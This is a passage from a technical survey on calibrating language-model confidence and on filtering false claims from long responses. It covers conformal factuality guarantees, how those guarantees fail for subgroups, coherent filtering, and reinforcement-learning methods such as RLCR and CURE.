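Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold so that the probability of a filtered response containing a false claim is at most $\alpha$, an error rate the user chooses. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that compares a new case with past cases whose outcomes are known. The method has four steps.

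1. Collect $n$ responses to typical prompts, split them into claims, score every claim and label it true or false. These are the calibration responses.
2. For each response, find the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is true. This safe threshold is the score of the response's highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has no false claim.
3. Sort the $n$ safe thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position $k$, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.
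4. In each new response, keep only the claims that score above that value.

Suppose nine calibration responses have safe thresholds of 0, 0.30, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58, 0.66, 0.75, 0.82 and 0.93, and the user accepts an error rate of 20%. Then $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest value is 0.82. If Falkmark's biography is the next response, the filter keeps the claims at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, which are all true. The biography's safe threshold is 0.70, the score of the Lund claim, so any threshold from 0.70 upwards would have removed every false claim.

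### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is about ranks. Put the new response together with the nine old ones. If all ten come from the same source, in no special order, then the new response's safe threshold is equally likely to be the lowest of the ten, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. It is among the eight lowest with a probability of 8/10. In those cases it lies below the eighth smallest of the other nine, so filtering at that value removes every false claim. In general, if no two safe thresholds are equal,

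$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P(\text{every kept claim is true}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The $n+1$ counts the new response, which is ranked along with the $n$ calibration responses. It also means the method needs at least 19 calibration responses for an error rate of 5%, because with fewer the required position is past the end of the list.

This argument doesn't require the claims to be independent. Each response enters the ranking as one number, the score of its worst mistake, whether its errors came singly or in clusters. The scores needn't be calibrated either. Squaring every confidence would also square the safe thresholds and the final threshold, so the filter would keep exactly the same claims. Multiplying claim confidences would guarantee the same 80% only if the scores were calibrated and the claims were independent. The conformal method needs neither condition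 because it sets its threshold using labelled whole responses.

The guarantee holds even when the scores are bad, but the filter then removes more content. If the scores were random, false claims would often score near the top, and the threshold would have to be so high that almost nothing remained. Even with good scores, a single false claim with a high score gives a calibration response a high safe threshold, and if enough calibration responses contain such a claim, the filter will delete most of the true claims in every new response.

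The guarantee holds only on average, in two senses. First, it averages over possible sets of calibration responses, so the real success rate for any one set can differ from the target. With a target of 80%, the standard deviation of that rate across sets is 12 percentage points for nine calibration responses and 4 for 99. Second, it averages over prompts. If half the prompts concern familiar people and half obscure ones, success rates of 95% and 65% meet an 80% target, even though someone who asks only about obscure people gets a 65% success rate.

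### What GPT-4's responses lost

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 biographies, 50 answers to questions from Google searches and 50 solutions to mathematics problems, all written by GPT-4. They labelled the claims themselves, after finding many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. The best practical score was a claim's agreement with five further responses.

Before filtering, about 25% of the biographies were entirely true. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. The search answers and mathematics solutions started at around 75%, and filtering raised both by about 15 points. It removed a quarter of the claims from the search answers and a tenth from the solutions. The filtered biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, still described his career at *The Globe and Mail* but omitted his date and place of birth and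 his award nominations.

These samples are small. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each set of 50 in half, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The average success rate stayed close to the target, but the rate varied from split to split with a standard deviation of about nine points.

They also describe a weaker version for users who can accept some errors. It guarantees, with probability $1-\alpha$, that at least a fraction $a$ of the kept claims is true. This is the threshold target for a whole response. In their tests, the weaker version retained few additional claims.

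### No false claim or few false claims

Work from 2026 limits the expected share of false claims among those kept:

$$E\left[\frac{\text{false claims kept}}{\text{claims kept}}\right] \le \alpha$$

Suppose filtering leaves 20 claims in every response, and half of the responses contain exactly one false claim while the rest contain none. The expected false share is 0.5 × 1/20 = 2.5%, which is within a limit of 5%. But the chance that a response contains a false claim is 50%, ten times that limit. Conversely, a filter that leaves an error in at most 5% of responses also keeps the expected false share at or below 5%, because the false share of a response is 0 when no claim is false and never more than 1.

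The false share is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. Falkmark's full biography has a false share of 1/5. Raising the threshold past 0.60 removes the true claim about the moss, which raises the share to 1/4. The share falls to 0 only when the threshold reaches 0.70. The standard method for limiting an expected loss assumes that the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter.

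Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, get round this by searching from the safe end. They start with the strictest threshold and lower it gradually. At each value they average the false shares of the calibration responses, together with one imaginary response whose kept claims are all false, and they stop before this average first exceeds $\alpha$. The resulting guarantee is slightly looser than the target:

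$$E[\text{false share}] \le \alpha + K\varepsilon$$

Here $K$ limits how fast the loss can change with the threshold, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration response replaces another. Strictly, the false share of a single response has no such limit, since it jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score. The experiment therefore supports the method better than the theorem does. On GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions, the false share stayed at or below the target at every level tested, and the method kept at least as many of the true claims as two alternatives.

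A guarantee of this kind can also be much looser than its nominal limit. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters claims that models make about images, using a version of P(True) as the score. Its nominal limit is 10%, but the method uses 400 calibration images to pick the best of up to 20,000 thresholds, and correcting for trying so many raises the limit to as much as 17%. Even the corrected limit holds only with 90% probability over the choice of calibration images.

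### Guarantees that fail for some groups

Liu and Wu examined claim calibration and whole-response guarantees on the same biographies. They took 8,541 people from questions users had asked Google and had Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct write a biography of each. They gathered attributes such as gender from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used single attributes and pairs of attributes to define 77 overlapping subgroups. They fitted each correction on 80% of the people, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

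At the claim level, they measured the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over confidence levels. The table shows the square roots of these averages for one case, Llama's biographies with agreement among resampled responses as the confidence score. Platt scaling passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve. Histogram binning shifts all the scores in a bin by that bin's average error.

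| Correction | All claims | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Histogram binning | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Histogram binning, with groups | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Platt scaling | 0.015 | 0.24 |
| Platt scaling, with groups | 0.012 | 0.08 |

After ordinary Platt scaling, the confidences look almost perfect overall, with a typical gap of 1.5 points, but in the worst subgroup the gap is 24 points. Liu and Wu report a ratio of about 263, which compares the squared errors, 0.0579 and 0.00022. On the scale of the confidences themselves, the worst subgroup's gap is about 16 times the overall one.

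The worst of 77 subgroups will look bad partly by chance, particularly if it is small. But chance can't explain most of this gap, because the version of Platt scaling that uses the groups is subject to the same chance variation on the same test data, and its worst squared error is only 0.0063.

That version adds a term to the fitted curve for each subgroup a person belongs to. The grouped version of histogram binning corrects the largest group errors one at a time, as Detommaso and colleagues' algorithm does. Both methods greatly reduced the worst-group error for the two models and three kinds of confidence score that Liu and Wu tried, and they usually improved overall calibration too. For the case in the table, adding the subgroup terms lowered Platt scaling's Brier score from 0.152 to 0.143 overall, and from 0.285 to 0.235 in the worst subgroup.

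At the response level, Liu and Wu applied conformal factuality with targets between 50% and 90%. Over all biographies, the fraction without a false claim almost exactly matched the target, but within subgroups it missed by up to 10 percentage points on average. They again tried two repairs. The first finds the subgroup that misses the target by the most, allowing for its size, and calculates a new threshold from that subgroup's own members. It then repeats this for the next subgroup. The second predicts a safe threshold for each biography from its claim scores and the person's subgroups.

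Both repairs brought the subgroups closer to the target in every comparison, but the gains were smaller than for claim calibration, where the error sometimes fell by a factor of ten or more. Liu and Wu suggest that having less calibration data may be one reason. A biography with 25 claims supplies 25 labels for calibrating claims but only one safe threshold.

How well a single threshold works also depends on the prompt's topic. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, calibrated one threshold on responses about eight topics, with a target of 80% of responses containing no false claim. They then trained a small network to predict a response's safe threshold from an embedding of its prompt, and divided the claim scores by that prediction before calibrating. The table gives the fraction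 of responses with no false claim for the topics where the single threshold did worst and best.

| Model and topic | One threshold | Adjusted to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, landmarks | 73% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B, inventions | 86% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 12B, artworks | 65% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 12B, movies | 88% | 80% |

The method does not use the topic's name as input, and its overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, because the calibration step uses responses that the network was not trained on. But the adjustment only redistributes the deletions. With or without it, the filter removed more than 80% of the correct claims and left fewer than five claims per response on average. The comparison with Mohri and Hashimoto's results is loose, because these models were smaller than GPT-4 and the confidence scores were different, but it shows how many correct claims can be lost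 to an 80% guarantee.

### Coherent factuality

In a chain of reasoning, deleting one step can make another meaningless. Rubin-Toles and colleagues describe a problem about points on a straight line. One step of GPT-4's solution calculates the slope as −3/2, a second gives it as −9/(*p* − 2), and a third begins "Setting these equal". Ordinary filtering removed the second step and kept the third. Every remaining claim was true, but a reader could no longer tell where the equation came from.

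Their remedy is coherent factuality, which here requires each step that the filter keeps to follow from what comes before it. GPT-4o first draws a graph of which steps depend on which. For any threshold, the filter removes the low-scoring steps and then every step that depends on a removed one. Varying the threshold produces a series of shorter and shorter solutions, from the full text to nothing. For each calibration problem, human annotators determine how much the filter must remove before the rest is coherent and correct, and the threshold for new problems comes from the same ranking argument as before. A poor graph therefore makes the filter remove good steps but doesn't break the guarantee.

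One version of the score also uses the graph. It averages a step's own score with the median score of the steps that build on it, so a step scores higher if those later steps look sound.

On the mathematics problems, 90% of the filtered solutions were coherent and correct when the method kept close to 80% of the steps, and 85% were when it kept nearly 90%. Ordinary conformal filtering fell short of its target under this stricter definition. A simpler fix, which applies ordinary filtering and then removes any steps that depend on deleted ones, often overshot the target and so deleted more than the user's target required.

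The filtered solutions are also better starting points. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave them back to the model with the original problem and asked it to fill in the gaps. Without the filtered solutions, 28% of the model's answers contained an error.

| Error rate allowed in filtering | Errors after ordinary filtering | Errors after coherent filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 17% | 11% |
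| 15% | 19% | 14% |

At the strictest setting, ordinary filtering hardly helped, perhaps because it left too many gaps in the argument.

A coherent solution can satisfy the guarantee without answering the question. With a 10% error rate allowed, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained the correct final answer, the same share as with ordinary filtering.

The approach doesn't transfer to biographies. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues asked for graphs of the claims in biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and sometimes circular, because facts about a person's life mostly don't depend on one another.

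### Emptied responses

A response with no claims has no false claims, so all these methods count it as a success. Suppose a filter empties half of the responses and leaves a false claim in 40% of the others. Overall, 20% of responses contain a false claim, which meets a guarantee of at most 20%. But a reader who receives a non-empty response has a 40% chance of getting one with a false claim. The share-of-errors guarantee has the same weakness when empty responses count as having a false share of 0, as they do in the work of Atabuzzaman and colleagues.

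Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the threshold can be high enough to leave responses uninformative or empty. In their test with an 80% target, most biographies lost about half their claims, so the success rate didn't come mainly from empty responses. Reporting the fraction of emptied responses and the error rate among the rest would show whether this is true of other results. An average number of kept claims, such as the one Rubashevskii and colleagues report, doesn't show this, since it could combine many empty responses with a few long ones.

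Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, measures error only among the outputs that a system actually shows. The outputs are structured ones, such as lists of names extracted from a text, and the system shows or withholds each of them whole. Let $\mu$ be the average error before anything is withheld and $p$ the fraction shown. The shown outputs contribute at most $\alpha p$ to the average error and the withheld ones at most $1-p$, so

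$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

No confidence score can get below this limit. About 75% of GPT-4's biographies contained a false claim, so a system that could only show or withhold whole biographies would have to withhold at least 69% of them to reach an error rate of 20%. Deleting claims avoids the limit because it turns a biography with an error into a shorter one without errors.

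### Changed prompts

The ranking argument assumes that new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts, and it can fail when only the topics change. Rubashevskii and colleagues' results imply that if users of the Gemma system began to ask only about artworks, the single threshold would give them a success rate of 65% instead of 80%, even if the model, scores and threshold stayed the same.

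Kotte tested larger changes by calibrating on one data set and applying the threshold to another, in cases where the average error before filtering exceeded the limit. The system missed its target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold as labels for new outputs arrive also missed it in 14 of 16, at all seven adjustment speeds Kotte tried. A separate monitor, which uses the true label of every new output, did not certify any of the 16. That was correct for most of them, but the monitor needs continuous labelling, which filtering was supposed to make unnecessary.

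### Rewriting and its alternative

The guarantee covers the list of kept claims, but the reader gets a text that a model writes by merging them. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that this model neither adds nor drops any claims. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) object that merging gives a language model another opportunity to invent something. They add that filtered responses can be incoherent or unhelpful, and that polishing cannot restore what an aggressive filter has removed. Even a text that faithfully states the remaining claims can mislead if the filter has deleted a true but doubtful claim, such as Falkmark's dismissal for forgery.

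Emmenegger and colleagues select among complete responses instead of removing claims from them. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a second model scores each claim, assuming that the earlier claims in the response are true. A response's score is the product of its claim scores. The method discards responses that score below a threshold and returns one of the rest, or declines to answer if none remain. The threshold again comes from labelled calibration responses, because the scores aren't exact conditional probabilities. If they were, a threshold of $1-\alpha$ would be enough.

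In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, this method met the chosen error rates and gave more useful responses than filtering did, especially where claims depend heavily on one another. However, it can only choose from the responses the model writes. If every biography the model writes of an obscure botanist contains a mistake, a filter can still return the correct claims, while a method that selects whole responses must either return a response with a mistake or decline to answer.

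## What experiments at both levels have found

Filters and selectors work only as well as the confidence scores they use. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* measured how good those scores are for individual claims and for whole responses, using the same text. It tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote biographies of 500 people, answered the 1,140 questions in LongFact, and described 7,917 people and things that users had mentioned to chatbots. GPT-4o split the responses into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia and Google results.

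Each claim got five scores. Two measured its agreement with 20 resampled responses, either counting or ignoring responses that didn't address the claim. Two were P(True), computed for the claim alone or with the topic of the response added. The fifth was a rating from 0 to 10. A response's score was the average of its claims' scores, and its target was the share of those claims that were true.

### What the squared errors and the ECE add

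The researchers conclude that models that look well calibrated by response are poorly calibrated by claim. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, scored by the fraction of resampled responses that support each claim, the expected calibration error was 10.0% by claim and 5.6% by response. The Brier score was 17.8% by claim and 3.3% by response.

The squared-error inequality nearly guarantees the drop in the Brier score, so only its size is informative. If each biography had 25 claims with unrelated errors that average out to zero, the response Brier score would be about 0.7%. The measured 3.3% suggests that claims in the same biography share some of their error. When the scorer ignored silent responses, the Brier score fell only from 37.3% to 18.1%, probably because most of the error was overconfidence shared by all the claims.

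No inequality forces the ECE to fall, so the ECE results are better evidence.

| Claim score | ECE by claim | ECE by response | Range of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, all responses | 10.1 | 5.7 | 2.4 to 5.9 |
| Resampling, silent responses ignored | 25.4 | 24.2 | −0.6 to 3.5 |
| P(True), claim alone | 22.8 | 12.8 | 4.8 to 14.2 |
| P(True), with topic | 19.8 | 10.0 | 1.5 to 16.5 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 18.1 | 16.6 | −0.9 to 5.6 |

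*In percent. Averages over the three smallest models and three datasets, calculated from the published figures. A negative gap means that the claims had the lower ECE.*

The gap is large for P(True), moderate for ordinary resampling and close to zero for the other two. Claim-level ECE was lower in four of the 45 combinations behind the table. The gap probably varies by method because ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, which is the same at both levels with equal weighting. A scorer that is overconfident almost everywhere is already close to this minimum at the claim level, so averaging can cancel little of its error. P(True) seems to be too high for some claims and too low for others in the same response, and averaging cancels those errors.

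The researchers' conclusion fits P(True) much better than it fits ratings. On Mistral 7B's biographies, P(True) with the topic included had an ECE of 24.8% by claim and 8.3% by response. The model's ratings were poorly calibrated at both levels, with an ECE above 40%.

Which scorer looks best can also depend on the level. On Mistral 7B's biographies, ordinary resampling was clearly better calibrated than P(True) with the topic at the claim level, with an ECE of 13.7% against 24.8%. At the response level, their ECEs were almost equal, at 8.5% and 8.3%, and P(True) had the higher rank correlation with the share of true claims, 0.80 against 0.75.

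Larger models gave better-calibrated ratings of biographies. The claim-level ECE of these ratings fell from 41.5% for Qwen2 7B to 11.4% for Qwen2 72B, while the ECE of resampling was about 11% for both. On LongFact, though, Qwen2 72B's ratings were slightly worse than Qwen2 7B's.

### Averaged claim scores against a single score

*Atomic Calibration* also tried four scores for the response as a whole: P(True), a rating, and two measures of how much resampled responses differ in meaning. On Llama 3 8B's biographies, these scores had rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.43 with the share of claims that were true, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the five averaged claim scores. Bouchard and colleagues likewise found that averaged claim scores usually predicted this share best.

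The cleanest comparison is between one rating for the whole biography and the average of the ratings for its individual claims, because the model answers much the same question in both cases.

| Model | Correlation, one rating | Correlation, averaged ratings | ECE, one rating | ECE, averaged ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.74 | 38.7% | 25.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 37.1% | 41.4% |
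| Qwen2 7B | 0.48 | 0.63 | 24.3% | 40.7% |

Rating the claims separately put the biographies in a better order for all three models, but it made calibration worse for two of them.

*Atomic Calibration* compares response-level confidence with the share of claims that are true, which favours averaging claim-level confidence. A model asked whether a whole biography is true might reasonably give a probability near zero because it expects a mistake somewhere. That would be a good estimate of the probability that every claim is true, but under this comparison it counts as a large error if half the claims are right.

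The researchers got their best claim scores by combining a resampling score $A$ with a score $B$ from questioning the model. One of their formulas shifts the weight according to the difference between the two:

$$C = \alpha' A + (1-\alpha')B, \qquad \alpha' = \alpha + \gamma(B-A)$$

Multiplied out, this is the ordinary weighted average minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$C = \alpha A + (1-\alpha)B - \gamma(B-A)^2$$

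On Llama 3 8B's biographies, the ordinary weighted average of the resampling score and the rating had an ECE of 10.9%, compared with 4.1% for the formula with the penalty. The penalty can only lower confidence, so it is useful if the scores are too high. The researchers tuned the constants on separate labelled data, so the method still needs labels. Combining two scores of the same kind, such as a rating and P(True), did not help.

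Combined claim scores were also useful for decisions about whole responses. When Llama 3 8B declined the 10% of biographies with the lowest confidence, the average share of true claims rose from 47.5% to 52.8%. Declining by semantic entropy, one of the measures of differing meaning, raised it to 48.5%. In another test, the researchers had three models write a biography of each person and kept the most confident one. The share of true claims was 55.6%, compared with 50.2% for the best single model and 48.4% when they chose by semantic entropy.

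### Ranking items and lines in SALT

The AUROCs in *Atomic Calibration* are pooled across responses, so they don't show how well a score distinguishes true claims from false ones within a single response. Amit and colleagues tested this on 50-odd models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used SALT, where a program can list every correct item, and computed most of the confidence scores from the probabilities the models assigned to their own output.

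They evaluated single items, such as one entry of a matrix, and lines, such as a row. A line counts as correct only if it matches the right answer exactly. In the pooled comparison, AUROC was significantly higher for lines than for items. In the within-response comparison of items, many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7, so their confidence was often little better than chance at finding the wrong items in an answer. (Amit and colleagues call these "macro-AUROC" and "micro-AUROC". The names have nothing to do with "macro calibration".)

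The familiar and obscure biographies had a pooled AUROC above chance even though their scores could not be used to find errors within a response. This effect can be larger for lines than for items. Suppose half the problems are easy, with each item right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each item right 50% of the time. The model gives every item in an easy problem the same high confidence and every item in a hard problem the same low confidence. Errors are otherwise independent.

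| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Items within one response | 0.50 |
| Items from all responses | 0.78 |
| Lines of five items from all responses | 0.89 |

The score is the same in all three rows. The pooled figure for items is good because most wrong items come from hard problems. The figure for lines is even better because small differences in difficulty compound across the items in a line. A line of five items is right 77% of the time in an easy problem and 3% in a hard one.

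This could account for part of the gap that Amit and colleagues found. They suggest that dependence between items and SALT's strict matching by position may both contribute, but they don't claim a full explanation. If a model leaves out one colour from a list, every later colour is in the wrong place and counts as an error, even if the model copied it correctly. The gap was larger in the word-list task than in DNA translation, which would fit if a model is more likely to skip a word than a letter in a one-to-one substitution, though that is a guess.

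Calibration showed a weaker trend in the opposite direction. The expected calibration error (ECE) was slightly lower on average for items than for lines, but when Amit and colleagues tested each task separately, the difference was significant only for DNA translation and word lists.

In experiments, the method that lowered ECE the most also made ranking worse. It replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin on training data. Unlike temperature or Platt scaling, it gives many items identical scores and can reverse the order of two bins.

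Calibration also changed over the course of a response. When an item's confidence was the average probability of its tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time), the ECE rose from roughly 0.2 near the beginning of an answer to above 0.5 near the end. In *Atomic Calibration*, confidence from P(True) and ratings was lower for later claims, which was at least the right direction. Resampling scores were lowest in the middle. The researchers suspect this is because biographies open and close with general statements, such as that the person is famous, which other samples repeat.

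### Reasoning and the ranking of errors

Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, only one of which had been trained to reason before answering. They also asked the models without this training to reason step by step. They report that overall, reasoning raised the fraction of correct items by 78% and improved the ECE by 61%, in relative terms, but lowered the AUROC by 23%. The median drops in AUROC were smaller, at about 2% for step-by-step prompts, 5% for reasoning models and 12% for the two together.

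Reasoning models had lower ECE because they were more accurate. At a given accuracy, they were no better calibrated than the other models. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.9 can also lower its ECE by becoming more accurate.

The loss of ranking is harder to explain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, so the words of its final answer get high probabilities whether or not the answer is right. That would make the probabilities too high, and their ECE was indeed 0.36 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. But their AUROC was 0.72, the highest of any method tested there. Inflated probabilities can still rank answers usefully, so something else may have caused the loss of ranking in SALT.

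### Why the two studies don't conflict

*Atomic Calibration* found worse calibration for the smaller unit, while SALT found slightly better calibration for it. These results may not conflict, because the larger units have different targets. *Atomic Calibration* compares confidence in a response with the share of its claims that are true, so overconfidence about one claim can offset underconfidence about another. In SALT, one bad item makes a whole line wrong, so there is no reason to expect the same cancellation. Amit and colleagues also rescaled many of their scores with labelled data before computing the ECE, while *Atomic Calibration* used raw scores.

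The ranking results look inconsistent too. Resampling had a claim-level AUROC of about 0.83 on biographies, far above the 0.45 to 0.7 in SALT. But the biography figure pools claims across responses, while SALT compares items within a response. Some of the 0.83 must come from famous people being easier than obscure ones, though a pooled AUROC doesn't show how much. The scores also differ, since resampling compares whole new responses and SALT mostly uses token probabilities from a single response. Resampled biographies may contain more information about individual errors than token probabilities do in a matrix product.

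SALT's tasks are also unusual. Amit and colleagues checked whether the confidence scores that did best on SALT also did best elsewhere. The rankings agreed fairly well for AIME, a mathematics competition, when the team used lines (rank correlations of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE). They agreed only weakly for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Neither AIME nor MMLU-Pro tests long factual prose.

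### What faulty labels do

SALT's labels are exact, while those in *Atomic Calibration* come from GPT-4o. The researchers checked 30 samples by hand and found an error rate of 6.4%, which includes mistakes in splitting answers into claims as well as wrong verdicts on those claims.

Random label errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong at random and true and false claims are about equally common, Amit and colleagues show that a true AUROC of $A$ becomes approximately

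$$A - e(2A-1)$$

With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect confidence score would have a measured AUROC of 0.90. If the 6.4% error rate in *Atomic Calibration* consisted entirely of random wrong verdicts, the measured AUROC of 0.83 would correspond to a true value of about 0.88.

The effect on calibration is less obvious and matters more for comparing the two levels. Suppose a claim has a correct confidence of $p$. With random label errors, the fraction of such claims labelled true is

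$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p + e(1-2p)$$

For claims with confidence $p = 0.9$ and a label error rate of $e = 0.064$, the expected measured accuracy is 0.85, so a perfectly calibrated scorer would seem overconfident by 5 points. At $p = 0.1$ it would seem underconfident by 5 points, and at $p = 0.5$ the measured accuracy would not change. If half the claims in each response have a confidence of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the claim-level ECE would be 5%, but the response score would be 0.5 and the response-level ECE would be 0.

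Bad labels alone can therefore produce a gap between the levels in the direction that *Atomic Calibration* reports. The average gap for ordinary resampling was only 4.4 points, so bad labels could explain a noticeable part of it, but they can't explain gaps of 10 points or more for P(True).

Label errors that depend on the same thing as the confidence are worse than independent ones. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that independent errors only add noise to a comparison of scoring methods, while shared biases favour some methods over others. In their main example, the shared bias comes from length. The probability of a whole answer falls with every added word, and long answers also tend to score lower on ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap with a reference answer.

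Suppose half of the answers are short and half are long, and half of each kind are correct. A confidence score that depends only on length has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the labels wrongly mark every long answer as incorrect, the measured AUROC rises to 0.83.

Santilli and colleagues saw this happen with real scores. They tested eight confidence methods on four models and four sets of questions, and labelled the answers in seven ways. Under several of the word-overlap and similarity measures, counting an answer's words or characters was competitive with proper confidence methods, but it ranked last when language models judged the answers. In a comparison on 450 answers, the language models' labels also agreed with human annotators more than the other labels did. That supports the labelling in *Atomic Calibration*, but the questions had short answers, and Santilli and colleagues warn that using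 the same model to judge and score answers could bring the problem back.

### Correcting scores for length

Even with good labels, a score can be biased by the length of the output. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, studied this bias in translation, news summaries and grade-school mathematics. When they scored outputs by the probability of the whole text, longer ones looked more uncertain. Averaging over tokens, the usual remedy, overcorrected in most cases and made longer outputs look more certain.

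They fit a straight line that predicts a text's uncertainty $u$ from its length $L$, and subtract the prediction:

$$u' = u - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

This suits translation, where quality hardly depends on length. In the mathematics problems, however, longer solutions were more often wrong, so a good score ought to drop with length. There they fit a second line to predict quality from length and put that trend back:

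$$u' = u - (\alpha L + \beta) - (\delta L + \gamma)$$

The second bracket is the predicted quality. Subtracting it makes uncertainty rise where quality falls. This version needs some outputs with known quality.

Vashurin and colleagues measured how much average quality improves as a system rejects its most uncertain outputs, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B's translations from Russian in one dataset, correcting for length bias raised the best result from 0.45 to 0.59. The correction did little for uncertainty scores based on the similarity of resampled outputs, which had less length bias to remove.

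The second version is the relevant one for biographies. Longer biographies have a lower share of true claims, so removing the entire effect of length would discard information about accuracy. If the target is the probability that every claim is true, confidence should fall with length even when all claims are equally reliable.

### Training a model to give one score

So far the models have not been trained to report their confidence. Damani and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the confidence that the model writes after it, the reward in their method, RLCR, is

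$$z - (q-z)^2$$

It might seem that a model could do well by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0, since the penalty would then be zero. But if an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $q = p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The same trick would work with a logarithmic penalty, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 would earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

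Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for many questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer to create uncertainty about it.

| Training | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tasks, ECE | Other tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
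| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

*The other tasks are six sets of questions that the training did not use.*

Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same with the two rewards, 63.0% for correctness only and 62.1% for RLCR. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain would get the same scores. RLCR also reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 in a separate experiment on mathematics.

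### Training a model to score its claims

RLCR produces one score for one short answer. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, wanted a score for every claim in a long response. Their method, CURE, has the model reason about the question and then list its claims, each with a confidence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in several steps:

1. They showed the model 2,987 examples in this format, after checking the claims against retrieved evidence and correcting the confidences.
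2. They used reinforcement learning to make the claims relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning.
3. They trained on pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidences, where the preferred one had high confidence in supported claims and low confidence in unsupported ones.
4. They rewarded factual accuracy, applying the reward only to the words of the claims so that it would not disturb the confidences.

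The reward in the last step is the sum of $z_k - 0.6$ over all claims $k$, where $z_k$ is 1 for a true claim. A claim is therefore worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true.

On FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to cause errors, CURE improved the ECE from 0.162 for the original model to 0.136 and the AUROC from 0.541 to 0.667. On biographies, the fraction of true claims rose from 46% to 66%, but the ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and the AUROC from 0.691 to 0.676. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's better calibration to its uniformly low confidence, which happened to match its low accuracy. That could explain the ECE but not the AUROC, because uniform confidence would have pushed the AUROC towards 0.5.

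CURE also drops claims with a confidence below 0.8 before it writes the final answer, which may account for some of the improvement in accuracy. Factual recall stayed close to the original model's, so the deletions can't have been drastic.

Liu and Wang also tried the RLCR approach of combining correctness and the Brier score in one reward, summed over the claims. About 95% of the resulting confidences were above 0.9. The best AUROC on FactBench was 0.621, although the ECE of 0.143 was nearly as good as CURE's and the Brier score was slightly better.

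They attribute this to the relatively weak reward signal for calibration. Suppose a model gives every claim a confidence of 0.95. Under the joint reward, replacing a false claim with a true one adds 1.90, while lowering the confidence in a false claim to 0.5 adds only 0.65. Reinforcement learning compares several responses to the same prompt, and these differ mostly in which claims they make, so the reward differences due to claims obscure the smaller ones due to confidence. The pairs in the third step avoid this because their claims are the same.

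### Whether gains carry over

The tests of RLCR and CURE don't show whether training at one level helps at the other. RLCR's tests use one score per short answer, and CURE's tests cover claim scores but not the calibration of whole responses. CURE's claim scores could be averaged and compared with the share of claims that are true, but if the main remaining fault is general overconfidence, averaging would not remove it.

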